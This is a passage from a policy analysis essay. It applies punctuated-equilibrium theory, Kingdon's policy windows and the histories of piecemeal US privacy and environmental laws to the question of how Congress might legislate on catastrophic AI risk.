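Average kurtosis was about 6 for elections, markets and news, 23 for the policy process and 72 for budgets. This broadly fits the theory, but hearings should have scored lower, since holding one is much easier than passing a statute, and executive orders scored lower than expected. Kurtosis depends heavily on a few extreme cases, so the researchers also fitted curves directly to the data. This produced an order much closer to the predicted one, with statutes having the longest tails outside the budget, followed by executive orders, a specialist journal's coverage of Congress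 and hearings.

Among roughly 3,300 yearly changes to American spending programmes, the most common was a real increase of 4 per cent. A bell curve would have produced 15 to 20 extreme values, but Cairney reports that 75 of the changes were increases of more than 160 per cent. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) attribute such patterns to "disproportionate information processing". Specialists filter out facts that don't fit their view of a policy, as the promoters of pesticides once did with environmental harm. When government finally takes in those facts, it reacts strongly to information it could have used years before.

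The pattern also appears outside the United States. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found it in the budgets of seven countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) compared institutions within the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that friction increased at later stages of the policy process in each country. Belgium and Denmark have parliamentary governments, so the American separation of powers can't fully explain the pattern.

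Evidence from Brazil complicates the role of friction. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found that the kurtosis of the country's budget changes fell modestly when it moved from dictatorship to democracy. A dictatorship usually has fewer people who can block a decision, so if vetoes were the only source of friction, kurtosis should have risen. They attribute the fall to a democracy's greater capacity to process information and its wider range of priorities. If they are right, a law requiring AI developers to report incidents could help legislators change policy earlier and by smaller amounts, as well as inform a regulator.

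### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon examined when large policy changes become possible. He drew on 247 interviews from the late 1970s with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport. He concluded that three "streams" run through government, each largely at its own pace.

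The problem stream contains the conditions that people think government should do something about. A worsening statistic or a focusing event, such as a disaster, can add a condition to this stream. In the proposal stream, specialists spend years drafting, criticising and combining ideas. Most ideas are dropped, and those that remain tend to be workable, affordable and compatible with the specialists' values. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and campaigns by organised interests.

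A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to connect their proposal to a problem and to favorable politics. Kingdon called the people who make this connection policy entrepreneurs. They are willing to spend time, money and reputation on a proposal, and they often have the proposal before the problem. Advocates of urban mass transit, for example, presented it as a cure for congestion, then for pollution, and later for the energy shortage.

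Policy windows close quickly. Officials may believe they have dealt with the problem, the event may fade from the news, or the people who cared may leave their posts. The economist Anthony Downs described a similar cycle in 1972, in which public alarm and enthusiasm give way to discouragement once people learn what a solution would cost. However, the organisations government creates during the enthusiasm can last for decades, as in the nuclear case. A mediocre proposal that is ready when a window opens may therefore beat a better one that needs another two years of work, and then stay in force for a long time.

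For this reason Kingdon thought that much of an entrepreneur's work came before the window opened. Entrepreneurs gave speeches, circulated drafts and introduced bills with no chance of passing, so that an idea would already be familiar when the window opened. He called this "softening up". California's vetoed SB 1047 may have done this by accident, because the dispute over it made legislators familiar with the subject before they passed the lighter SB 53.

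Kingdon also described spillover, in which success on one subject opens a window for a neighbouring one. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, reformers could use the same arguments and a tested coalition to push for deregulating trucking. Spillover is the main reason to doubt that a narrow law only reduces the pressure for further legislation. But it depends on how similar the two subjects are. An AI transparency law might make an audit law easier to pass, while a law on AI-generated images probably wouldn't.

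If an AI disaster opened a policy window at the end of 2026, advocates would already have state statutes to copy, a long federal draft and several rival bills.

### What the theories can and cannot predict

Critics wondered at first whether Baumgartner and Jones had simply picked dramatic cases. The two then collected data on the whole of American government over half a century and found the same pattern. Its cause is harder to establish. Bandwagons and fads also produce long quiet periods and sudden bursts, and Jones and colleagues conceded that their method could not separate these from friction. *Why are policy agendas punctuated* tested the two explanations with Belgian data on the media and parliament and found that each contributed independently, so removing the filibuster would reduce friction but wouldn't stop politicians from following one another.

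Researchers also disagree about how to measure policy change. The 2003 study used graphs with logarithmic scales to argue that budgets follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme changes are especially common. In 2020 Jones, Matthias Fatke and Christian Breunig cautioned other researchers about that method, as *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* explains. Many researchers now use a version of kurtosis called L-kurtosis, which is easier to compare across countries and periods, but Workman and Thomas (2024) note "ample debate" over whether it captures what the theory is about. These disputes do not imply that changes in policy follow a bell curve, but they do mean that a difference between two kurtosis scores deserves less trust than the general finding that policy changes unevenly.

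Gary Mucciaroni argued in 1992 that the streams in Kingdon's theory influence one another more than Kingdon had allowed, and that the theory neglects institutions. Kingdon later accepted that the streams sometimes connect before a window opens. A more basic problem is that windows are much easier to recognise afterwards. If a bill passes, an analyst can say that the window was open, and if it fails, that the window was closed or the entrepreneur was clumsy. Unless analysts say in advance whether a window is open, hardly any result could count against the theory.

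Neither theory predicts when a leap will come. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and compare policy to earthquakes. Geologists know how often large earthquakes occur relative to small ones, but cannot predict when the next large one will come. In the worked example, accumulated pressure stood at 8 after year 5. If year 6 had added 1 point instead of 4, officials would have made one more small change, and nobody would have noticed how near the leap had been. In real politics, no one can measure either the pressure or the threshold. It is fair to say that alarm about AI raises the chance of a large federal law, but neither theory gives a basis for saying that one is due.

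The evidence is weaker still on whether a leap would produce a comprehensive law. The data on statutes count how many laws Congress passed in each of 19 subject areas, so a sweeping safety act and an act that renames an agency each count as one. Budget data measure money, and a narrow programme can triple its budget without taking on any new duty. The Social Security law of 1950 was enormous, but it mainly enlarged an existing programme.

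One finding does favour a large first law on AI. In the data of Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, government entered new fields in larger jumps than it left old ones. A large law could still omit audits or the power to stop a model. What it covered would depend on which proposals were ready and what their supporters had to give up to get the votes.

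## What did fifty years of separate US privacy laws achieve?

Since 1970 Congress has passed a series of privacy laws, each for one kind of record or business, but never a general one. This long record offers evidence on how well piecemeal laws protect people and whether they make a comprehensive law more or less likely.

### How the patchwork grew

| Year | Federal law | Records covered | What prompted it |
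|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Credit bureaus' files | Hearings on secret and inaccurate files |
| 1974 | Privacy Act | Federal agencies' files | Watergate and fear of government computers |
| 1988 | Video Privacy Protection Act | Video rentals | Publication of a Supreme Court nominee's rentals |
| 1994 | Driver's Privacy Protection Act | State motor vehicle records | The murder of an actress |
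| 1996 | Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Files of health providers and insurers | The move to electronic insurance claims |
| 1998 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Data that websites collect from children under 13 | A federal survey of children's websites |
| 1999 | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Financial companies' customer data | A law allowing banks and insurers to merge |

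In the 1960s, American credit bureaus kept files on people's debts, drinking, marriages and reputations among their neighbours. Most people had no way to see their own file. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave them a right to learn what it contained and to dispute mistakes. One of the largest bureaus, the Retail Credit Company, renamed itself Equifax in 1975.

The 1974 law could have been a general privacy law. A year earlier, an advisory committee to the federal health department had proposed a code of fair practice for every computerised system of personal data, public or private. Senator Sam Ervin introduced a bill that covered companies and state governments as well as federal agencies. Congress kept the part on federal agencies and created a commission to study the rest. In 1977 the commission recommended separate rules for different industries, so the patchwork was partly a deliberate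 choice.

Later laws closely followed particular scandals. In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of 146 films that Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork and his family had rented. The films were innocuous, but members of Congress rented films too, and the next year they passed the video law, which covered films but not books. Some states have since gone further, according to *Video Privacy Protection Act*, a history by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Michigan's law, for example, also covers buying, renting and borrowing books.

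The law on driver records came after an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer in 1989. The killer had hired a private investigator, who got her home address from California's motor vehicle department. Congress restricted the release of such records in 1994, as part of a large crime bill.

Other privacy rules passed inside larger bills. The children's law was part of an omnibus spending act, and the financial rules were part of a law that mainly loosened restrictions on banks. HIPAA was mostly about health insurance. Its drafters expected Congress to struggle over medical privacy, so they gave Congress three years to pass detailed rules and told the health department to write them if Congress failed. Congress missed the deadline in 1999, and most hospitals and insurers had to comply with the department's rules from 2003. This kind of fallback is useful in any field where vetoes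 are likely, because rules get written even if Congress doesn't act.

### One blood-sugar reading

When a hospital measures a patient's blood sugar, HIPAA applies to the reading because the hospital bills insurers electronically. The hospital may send the reading to the patient's insurer to get paid, or to a contractor that accepts the same duties, but generally can't sell the reading without the patient's permission.

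The patient then asks the hospital to send the reading to a diabetes app. If the app's developer works for the hospital, HIPAA still applies. If the patient chose the app independently, HIPAA stops applying once the app receives the reading. The developer can then pass the reading to an advertising company, which can infer that the patient has diabetes, and a data broker can sell that inference. If a life insurer buys it to decide on the patient's application, the credit law of 1970 may apply, because it also covers reports used to judge eligibility for insurance. The patient's information can therefore move from the protection of one federal law to that of another, with little protection in between.

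The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can still punish a developer that lies about what it does with data. A 2009 FTC rule also requires health apps to notify users of unauthorised disclosures. The FTC first enforced it in 2023, against GoodRx, a medicine discount company that had shared users' health information with Facebook and Google. GoodRx paid $1.5 million. Washington State passed its own health data law the same year. *Full of Holes* (Fitzgerald and Bernstein, 2023) still called the gaps between the federal sector laws "massive".

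This gap is a case of policy drift. HIPAA's protections depend on who holds the information, which made sense in 1996, when hospitals, doctors and insurers held nearly all of it. The law came to cover a smaller share of health data without Congress weakening it, because phones and apps moved a large share of that data to companies it had never covered.

### What worked

The right to dispute a credit report has helped many people. In a study the FTC published in 2013, about one in five participants found an error on at least one of their three reports that a credit bureau then corrected. This means errors were also still common more than forty years after the law passed.

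The clearest success of piecemeal legislation came from the states. In April 2002 an intruder broke into a California state computer holding payroll data on about 265,000 public employees, including legislators. The employees did not hear of it for weeks. That year California enacted the first breach-notification law, which required organisations to tell residents when an unauthorised person acquired certain unencrypted personal data, such as a name with a Social Security number. The law set no security standard and did not forbid anyone to collect the data.

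In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained their records. Officials in other states asked about their own residents, and the company eventually notified about 145,000 people across the country. Other legislatures then copied California's law requiring companies to notify people of such breaches. The last two states, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in 2018, so all 50 states had adopted one within 16 years without an act of Congress.

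In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. They used consumers' reports of identity theft to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. Their method controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

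That is a modest effect. The paper cites an estimate that breaches caused up to 35 per cent of known identity thefts. In a state with 1,000 cases a year, breaches would cause at most 350, and the laws would prevent about 21 of those. The true effect could be larger. A breach letter may lead more victims to report a theft, which makes the law look less effective, and a company that notifies people everywhere, as ChoicePoint did, also helps people in states without a law. But the estimate is not especially firm, because an earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

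The Equifax breach showed the limits of breach notification. In 2017 attackers exploited a known software flaw that the company had failed to fix, and took data on about 147 million people, nearly half the country. Those people couldn't take their business elsewhere, because lenders supply the data and consumers don't choose their credit bureau. Congress held hearings and in 2018 made it free to freeze a credit file, as part of a law that mainly loosened banking rules. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle federal, state and consumer claims. Congress still passed neither a general privacy law nor a national breach-notification law.

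### Why the general bills failed

California changed the politics of privacy legislation in 2018, when it passed the California Consumer Privacy Act. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the state ballot, and legislators passed the act in about a week so that he would withdraw it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had taken effect a month earlier. The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* (2025) describes this as a recurring pattern in technology policy, in which Congress hesitates, Europe regulates, and California follows.

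Large technology companies that had resisted a general federal law now asked for one, provided it replaced the state laws. The preference has lasted. *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) praised a Republican privacy bill for setting a uniform national standard. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* reports that Democrats have preferred a federal minimum standard, so that states can respond to new technology.

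The other main dispute is over a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law. Consumer groups want one because regulators can pursue only a few cases. Businesses fear class actions in which small sums per person add up to an enormous total. Facebook, for example, paid $650 million to settle a suit under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans.

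In principle, a trade could settle both disputes. In 2020, Cameron Kerry, a former Commerce Department official, and his colleagues proposed a "grand bargain" in which businesses would get substantial preemption of state laws and consumers would get strong protections and some ability to sue. Kerry's *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026) recounts how two attempts at such a bargain failed.

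The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to becoming a comprehensive federal privacy law. Its sponsors were the leading Democrat and Republican on the House commerce committee and the leading Republican on its Senate counterpart. The bill would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed to provide a product or service, or for other listed purposes. It would also have banned discriminatory uses of data, let individuals sue within limits, and overridden some state laws. The House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on July 20.

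The full House never voted on the bill. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, had not joined the deal, and California's leaders objected to losing parts of their state's law. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and a Californian, declined to bring the bill to the floor. Some influential California representatives told Kerry they would have defied Pelosi and voted for it, but they had no chance to do so because the Speaker largely controls which bills the House considers. In Tsebelis's terms, Pelosi was a veto player whose agreement the bill still needed after the committee vote.

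Cantwell and the committee's leading Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Some Republicans opposed its ban on discrimination, so McMorris Rodgers removed it, and many civil rights and consumer groups then withdrew their support. Ted Cruz, the leading Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed private lawsuits. House Republican leaders signaled that they would not take up the bill, and it collapsed before a full committee vote scheduled for June 27.

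In 2019, Kerry had called preemption and private suits "endgame" issues. Drafters had plenty of workable language for both, so the obstacle was political choice. This bears on whether the bills failed because they were too broad, since the 2022 committee had already agreed on most of the difficult detail, including what data companies could collect and what rights people would have.

### The position in late 2026

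Near the end of 2026, Congress still had not passed a general privacy law. House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April after working on it without Democrats. Kerry calls its main provisions a composite of existing state laws, close to their lowest common denominator. The bill would broadly override state laws and allow no private lawsuits. Bloomberg Government reports that Frank Pallone, the committee's leading Democrat, said it "protects corporations and their bottom line". Quinlan (2026) reports in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that a June hearing split along party lines. By September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of passage that year was "vanishingly small".

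Five states had general privacy laws when the House committee voted in July 2022. Eight more passed them in 2023, seven in 2024 and none in 2025, according to JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws*. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont followed in 2026, bringing the total to 24. Their laws take effect between January 2027 and January 2028. Some counts give 23, according to Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws*, because they leave out Florida, whose law applies mainly to companies with over $1 billion in revenue.

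Massachusetts could be next. Its House voted 146 to 0 in June for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data and allow some private suits (WBUR, *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026). The bill had not become law by October, when Suresh argued that it needed a private right of action (*To maximize consumer protection*, 2026). Disagreement over who may enforce a general law can evidently delay it even when legislators agree on the law itself.

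### Did the narrow laws delay a broad one?

The history gives some support to the view that the separate laws made a comprehensive one harder to pass. Each federal law dealt with the grievance that had attracted attention, so the people with that grievance had less reason to keep campaigning. The laws also divided the work among committees. Financial privacy has its own statute and belongs to the House Financial Services Committee, so in 2026 Republicans produced a second bill to rewrite that statute alongside the SECURE Data Act. Anyone who wants a single set of rules must now coordinate the committees responsible for the two bills, along with industries that have already paid to comply with older rules.

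But it is hard to show that Congress would have passed a general law if it had refused the narrow ones. It rejected Ervin's version in 1974, before most of the narrow laws existed. In 2022, with all of the narrow laws in force, there was still demand for a broad bill, and one won 53 of 55 committee votes before failing over state authority. The narrow federal laws seem to have removed some of the pressure for a general law and created some obstacles to it, but they probably did not decide the outcome.

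The effect of state laws is easier to see. They both help and hinder federal legislation. California's law gave businesses a reason to want a federal law, which helped to produce the bills of 2022 and 2024. But each new state law gives more members of Congress a home-state law to defend. Kerry expects state officials and legislators to resist any federal law that would reduce their constituents' protection. He contrasts this with the earlier position of Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who was willing to accept a federal law at least as strong as Colorado's.

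State laws that resemble one another can also reduce the pressure from business. The law firm Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) found that the four new laws largely follow a "familiar" framework. That framework comes from a bill that failed in Washington State but became the template for Virginia's 2021 law and most later ones. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted Virginia's bill. A company that already complies with twenty similar laws can usually add another at moderate cost. The template has now shaped the SECURE Data Act, so weak early state laws may have lowered the national standard that Republicans propose.

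The think tank R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) argues that experience with privacy legislation shows narrow measures have the best chance and that a large AI bill would be too unwieldy to pass. Recent events partly support this. House leaders put a children's online safety package ahead of general privacy legislation in December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring*, and the House passed a children's bill the following June. But narrowing the subject did not remove the dispute over preemption. The children's bill still needed changes to meet Democratic concerns about privacy and state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026), and Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that key senators opposed the version the House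 passed.

Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, recommends a mixture of the two approaches, in which Congress first passes a comprehensive privacy law and then passes separate, specialised AI laws. Stout argues that covering privacy and AI in the same law would cause confusion and overreach. This is sensible advice about drafting, but it would delay AI legislation until Congress passes a comprehensive privacy law, which it has repeatedly failed to do.

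Credit reporting is a more encouraging precedent for a bargain. In 1996 Congress barred states from legislating on several credit-reporting matters until 2004. As the deadline approached, lenders and credit bureaus wanted the bar extended, which gave consumer advocates leverage. The resulting 2003 law made the bar permanent but also gave everyone free yearly credit reports and new protections against identity theft. A sunset on preemption can therefore force Congress to return to a subject, though it doesn't guarantee that the states will get their authority back.

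### Where the comparison with catastrophic AI risk breaks down

Piecemeal legislation suits privacy well. Breaches happen constantly, so legislators get feedback. Most victims can eventually repair their credit, though Schaeffer's murder shows that some privacy harms are irreversible. A law that protects bank records is useful even if no law protects app data. The country could tolerate waiting 16 years for the last state to adopt breach notification, but it may not have that long to close a gap in rules on AI models that can help make biological weapons.

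Breach notification also relies on victims to protect themselves, for example by freezing a credit file or closing an account when they receive a letter. People can do very little when they learn that an AI model has helped a stranger to design a pathogen, so an AI incident report has to reach an official with the power to act. The 6.1 per cent estimate is therefore almost no help in predicting how much AI incident reporting would reduce catastrophic risk.

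General privacy laws also apply to many businesses in nearly every industry, while frontier AI laws apply to only a handful of developers. A developer that changes how it trains or tests a model to satisfy one state usually changes the model for everyone, much as ChoicePoint ended up notifying people outside California. One strict state could therefore protect the whole country from some AI risks, but the national effect of its rules also gives developers a stronger reason to seek a federal ceiling.

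Private lawsuits would be less useful against catastrophes than against privacy violations. A company can pay for a data breach, but the damage from an engineered pandemic could exceed a developer's total assets, and many of the victims would be dead. Supporters of a catastrophic-risk law might therefore be more willing to give up private lawsuits than privacy advocates have been, and preemption would then be the harder of the two disputes.

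Catastrophic AI risk is also now on the congressional agenda, where general privacy has struggled to stay. When Zweifel-Keegan explained why the privacy bill had so little chance in 2026, he listed catastrophic AI risk among the priorities competing with it.

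## What did US environmental law gain and lose by being written in parts?

Between 1969 and 1980 Congress passed about a dozen major environmental statutes. Most were far broader than the privacy laws. The Clean Air Act applied to factories, power stations and cars in every state. But Congress dealt with water, waste and chemicals in separate statutes, each with its own standards and procedures, and never set out how they should fit together. The legal scholar Lakshman Guruswamy described the decade's legislation as "sweeping, but piecemeal". Environmental law is a fairer test of piecemeal legislation than privacy law because many of its separate statutes were strong.

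### A decade of strong laws

Until 1970, states and cities handled most pollution control. *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* reports that few states ran serious programmes, because their officials wanted economic growth and environmental groups in most states had little influence. Congress then passed half a dozen sweeping statutes within three years, "almost without serious opposition" (The Wilson Quarterly, 1987). More followed over the rest of the decade.

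| Year | Statute | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | National Environmental Policy Act | Federal agencies' studies of how their projects affect the environment |
| 1970 | Clean Air Act | Pollution from factories, power stations and vehicles |
| 1972 | Clean Water Act | Discharges into rivers, lakes and coastal waters |
| 1974 | Safe Drinking Water Act | Public water supplies |
| 1976 | Resource Conservation and Recovery Act | Hazardous waste, from creation to disposal |
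| 1976 | Toxic Substances Control Act | Industrial chemicals |
| 1980 | Superfund law | The clean-up of contaminated sites |

*The Tragedy of Distrust in the Implementation of Federal Environmental Law* (Lazarus, 1991) reports an average vote of 76 to 5 in the Senate and 331 to 30 in the House for the major environmental bills of the 1970s. One senator who voted reluctantly for the drinking water bill said that opposing it was "like voting against home and mother". The vote totals overstate the agreement, because legislators fought over many provisions before the final votes. Still, when President Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act over its cost, both chambers overrode him within two days.

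The laws were strong mainly because they left officials and companies little room to delay. The Clean Air Act required a 90 per cent cut in the main pollutants from new cars by the mid-1970s, although manufacturers did not yet know how to achieve it. Congress later postponed the deadline, but manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars in 1975. The act also required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on common air pollutants that would protect health with a margin of safety. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when setting these limits.

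The Clean Water Act made it illegal for a factory or sewage works to discharge pollutants into a river without a permit, so officials didn't have to prove that a particular discharge had hurt anybody. Most of the statutes also let citizens sue a polluter, or sue EPA for neglecting a duty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used this right when EPA failed to list lead as an air pollutant. It won in 1976, and EPA set a limit on lead two years later.

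Lazarus attributes much of this strictness to distrust. Many legislators expected EPA to give in to industry or to the White House, so they wrote its duties in detail. By 1989 Congress and the courts had given the agency about 800 deadlines. EPA had met about 14 per cent of the deadlines Congress set, a third of which allowed six months or less. Companies or environmental groups had challenged more than 80 per cent of its major rules in court. When EPA missed deadlines on hazardous waste, Congress responded in 1984 by setting more than 60 new ones.

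Without deadlines, EPA might have done less. But an agency with 800 deadlines can't decide for itself which danger matters most, and in practice whoever sues first often decides. A new AI regulator with only a few engineers and thirty rules to write in a year would face a similar problem.

### What cleaner air was worth

Congress required EPA to estimate the costs and benefits of the Clean Air Act. The agency's first study, published in 1997, covered 1970 to 1990 and concentrated on six pollutants for which it had good data (*Valuing the Clean Air Act*, 2012). EPA compared the American economy under the rules that actually applied with one in which pollution controls stayed at their 1970 level while the economy grew. It estimated the difference in emissions, then the resulting difference in air quality, then how many illnesses and deaths the act had prevented, and gave each illness and death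 a dollar value. Its central estimate was $22 trillion in benefits, within a range of roughly $6 trillion to $49 trillion, against about $0.5 trillion in costs.

EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020*, a 2011 study, did the same for the amendments Congress passed in 1990. It estimated that they would prevent over 230,000 early deaths in 2020 alone. It put that year's benefits at almost $2 trillion and the costs at $65 billion, a ratio of about 30 to 1.

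Critics raised several objections. Randall Lutter and Richard Belzer complained in *EPA Pats Itself on the Back* (2000) that the agency was judging its own work, although outside experts reviewed the studies. The 1997 comparison assumed that without the act, states and companies would have done nothing more after 1970, though some cities had already been cleaning their air. The estimates of deaths come from research that compared people in cleaner and dirtier cities, who may differ in other ways. EPA also valued an older person's early death the same as a younger person's. A favourable total doesn't mean that every rule was worth its cost.

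About 85 per cent of the benefits in the 2011 study come from avoiding deaths linked to fine particles. If EPA counted twice as many of these avoided deaths as it should have, and valued each at twice the right amount, the 2020 benefits would fall from $2 trillion to about $725 billion, which is still 11 times the costs. Even if none of these avoided deaths were counted, the benefits would be about $300 billion, or more than four times the costs. The exact ratio is uncertain, but the act was very probably worth far more than it cost.

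It achieved this without a general environmental statute. Cleaner air saved lives while the country's chemicals law barely worked, so a law that covers only one medium can be very valuable if its duties are strong enough.

### How a fix for air polluted water

The weakness of separate laws is that complying with one can create a problem that falls under another. To meet the Clean Air Act, many power stations that burned high-sulphur coal installed scrubbers, which removed sulphur dioxide from the exhaust but left sludge that had to be put on land. Each ton of sulphur dioxide removed left three to six tons of sludge, according to Erling (2001), in *Approaches to Integrated Pollution Control*.

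A more serious case involved methyl tertiary butyl ether (MTBE), a gasoline additive that refiners had used since the late 1970s to replace the octane once provided by lead. The 1990 amendments required gasoline in the smoggiest cities to contain at least 2 per cent oxygen by weight from 1995, so that it would burn more cleanly. Congress didn't say which additive refiners should use. Most chose MTBE, partly because of its price, and gasoline had to contain about 11 per cent MTBE by volume to meet the requirement.

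The Congressional Research Service's *MTBE in Gasoline* (2006) reports that officials credited the new gasoline with cutting ground-level ozone in Los Angeles by 18 per cent in the 1996 smog season. California's environmental agency estimated that it reduced the cancer risk from vehicle emissions by 30 to 40 per cent. It is less clear how much the added oxygen contributed, and a National Academy of Sciences panel thought the additives had little effect on ozone.

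But gasoline also leaks from underground tanks. MTBE dissolves in water much more readily than gasoline's other components, travels quickly through soil and breaks down slowly. In 1996 MTBE contamination shut wells that had supplied about half of the water in Santa Monica, California. When EPA considered a ban, it noted that the US Geological Survey had detected MTBE in 21 per cent of the groundwater it tested in areas that used MTBE in the new gasoline, compared with 2 per cent in areas that used conventional gasoline.

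Most of the contamination was slight. An expert panel reported in EPA's *Achieving Clean Air and Clean Water* (1999) that 5 to 10 per cent of drinking water supplies in areas of heavy use contained detectable MTBE, but only about 1 per cent had more than 20 parts per billion. The usual complaint was a bad taste or smell, but that was enough to make some suppliers abandon wells.

EPA then had trouble finding a law that would let it act. The Clean Air Act let it regulate fuel additives that harmed the air but not those that harmed water. The hazardous waste law covered the leaking tanks, and the drinking water law covered the public supply but not private wells. The expert panel asked Congress to remove the oxygen requirement and to clarify who could restrict an additive that threatened water. In March 2000 the agency turned to the Toxic Substances Control Act. EPA's *Advance Notice of Proposed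 Rulemaking to Control MTBE in Gasoline* (2000) listed a total ban as a possible outcome, but the agency never issued the rule.

About half the states restricted or banned MTBE themselves. In 2005 Congress ended the oxygen requirement, effective May 2006, and extended EPA's power over fuels to cover water pollution. Refiners hurried to stop using MTBE by May 2006, though no federal law required it. According to the Congressional Research Service, they feared liability, since water suppliers and others had already filed hundreds of lawsuits over clean-up costs estimated in the billions of dollars.

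A single statute might not have prevented the mistake. EPA already had both air and water offices, and scientists had worried about MTBE in groundwater since the 1980s. The expert panel noted that Congress also wanted the oxygen requirement to serve energy and farm policy, since refiners could meet it with ethanol made from grain. A comprehensive statute could have contained the same bargain. But a statute that gave EPA general power over additives would have let it correct the mistake in 1999 instead of waiting six years for Congress.

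### The single statute that nobody introduced

In 1988 the Conservation Foundation, a Washington research group, used some EPA money to draft a 200-page model act combining provisions from nine laws, including those on air, water, waste, pesticides and noise. Frances Irwin, of the foundation's environmental quality programme, described it in EPA Journal's *Protecting the Earth* (1989). The act would have created a cabinet department with one mission, and given a large factory one permit for everything it released. It would also have made it illegal to discharge any pollutant without a permit, unless the law or its administrators had made an exemption.

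The draft also replaced the different standards in the nine laws with a single test, the "prevention of unreasonable risk". Officials would weigh the danger to people and nature, the cost, the effect on innovation, the available substitutes, the feasibility of the action and its effect on other countries. They would give the most weight to the benefits of acting, and would not have to express everything in money.

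Irwin stressed that the draft was a research tool, not a bill for Congress. It never became a bill, even though William Reilly, the foundation's former president, took over EPA in 1989. A year later Congress amended the Clean Air Act alone, adding the oxygen requirement that led to heavy use of MTBE. Erling reported in 2001 that none of the proposals for a single statute had succeeded, and didn't expect any to.

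The structure of Congress was one obstacle to consolidation. Lazarus counted eleven House committees and nine Senate committees with some authority over the environment, along with up to a hundred subcommittees. Legislators who thought EPA too weak and those who thought it too strong both resisted consolidation, because each group would have lost influence over the agency. Nixon created EPA in 1970 to treat the environment as a "single, interrelated system", and planners wanted to organise it by tasks such as research and enforcement. Its first head, William Ruckelshaus, instead kept separate air and water offices, partly because he expected objections from legislators and environmental groups who were organised that way.

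Some scholars also criticized the idea of integrating environmental regulation. Charles Lindblom, a theorist of policymaking by small steps, argued in 1973 that because everything in the environment is connected, it is "beyond our capacity to control in one unified policy". There is no common unit for comparing a dirtier river with cleaner air. James Krier and Mark Brownstein argued that supporters of integration had little evidence it would do what they promised. Several European countries did adopt single permits for large factories, but Erling reviewed the European and American attempts and found very few permits that actually weighed all the effects together.

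Some kind of reform nevertheless had wide support. Thomas Adams, who had run enforcement at EPA, and his co-author Cox called for one coherent structure in *The Environmental Shell Game and the Need for Codification*. *EPA analyzed*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by Terry Davies and Jan Mazurek, lists the drawbacks of the existing structure: the agency has no founding statute with a clear mission and can't set rational priorities among its programmes. Newswise (1998) reported that Davies, who had helped plan EPA in 1970, blamed Congress for the fragmentation. He admitted that there was no consensus on a remedy, and said that waiting for one would mean waiting forever.

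EPA partly made up for the lack of a single statute covering air and water by writing its air and water rules for paper mills together and checking how each would affect the other medium. This "cluster rule" took from 1993 to 1998 to complete and was still legally two sets of standards, but it needed no new statute. Agencies with separate powers over AI could coordinate their rules in the same way if their existing powers were adequate.

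### A broad law that barely worked

Congress had already passed one law that covered every medium, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It gave EPA authority over industrial chemicals wherever they ended up, including in consumer products. Erling cites a description of it as the agency's "only truly integrated statute". It left pesticides, food and drugs to other laws, but on paper it gave EPA strong powers to order tests and to restrict or ban chemicals.

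About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the law took effect, and companies could keep selling them until EPA acted. Before ordering tests on a chemical, the agency usually had to show that it might be dangerous or that people had substantial exposure to it, but the evidence of danger was often what the tests would have provided. Over the next four decades, EPA required testing of only a few hundred chemicals and restricted about five. One of these was the group called PCBs, which Congress had singled out in the act.

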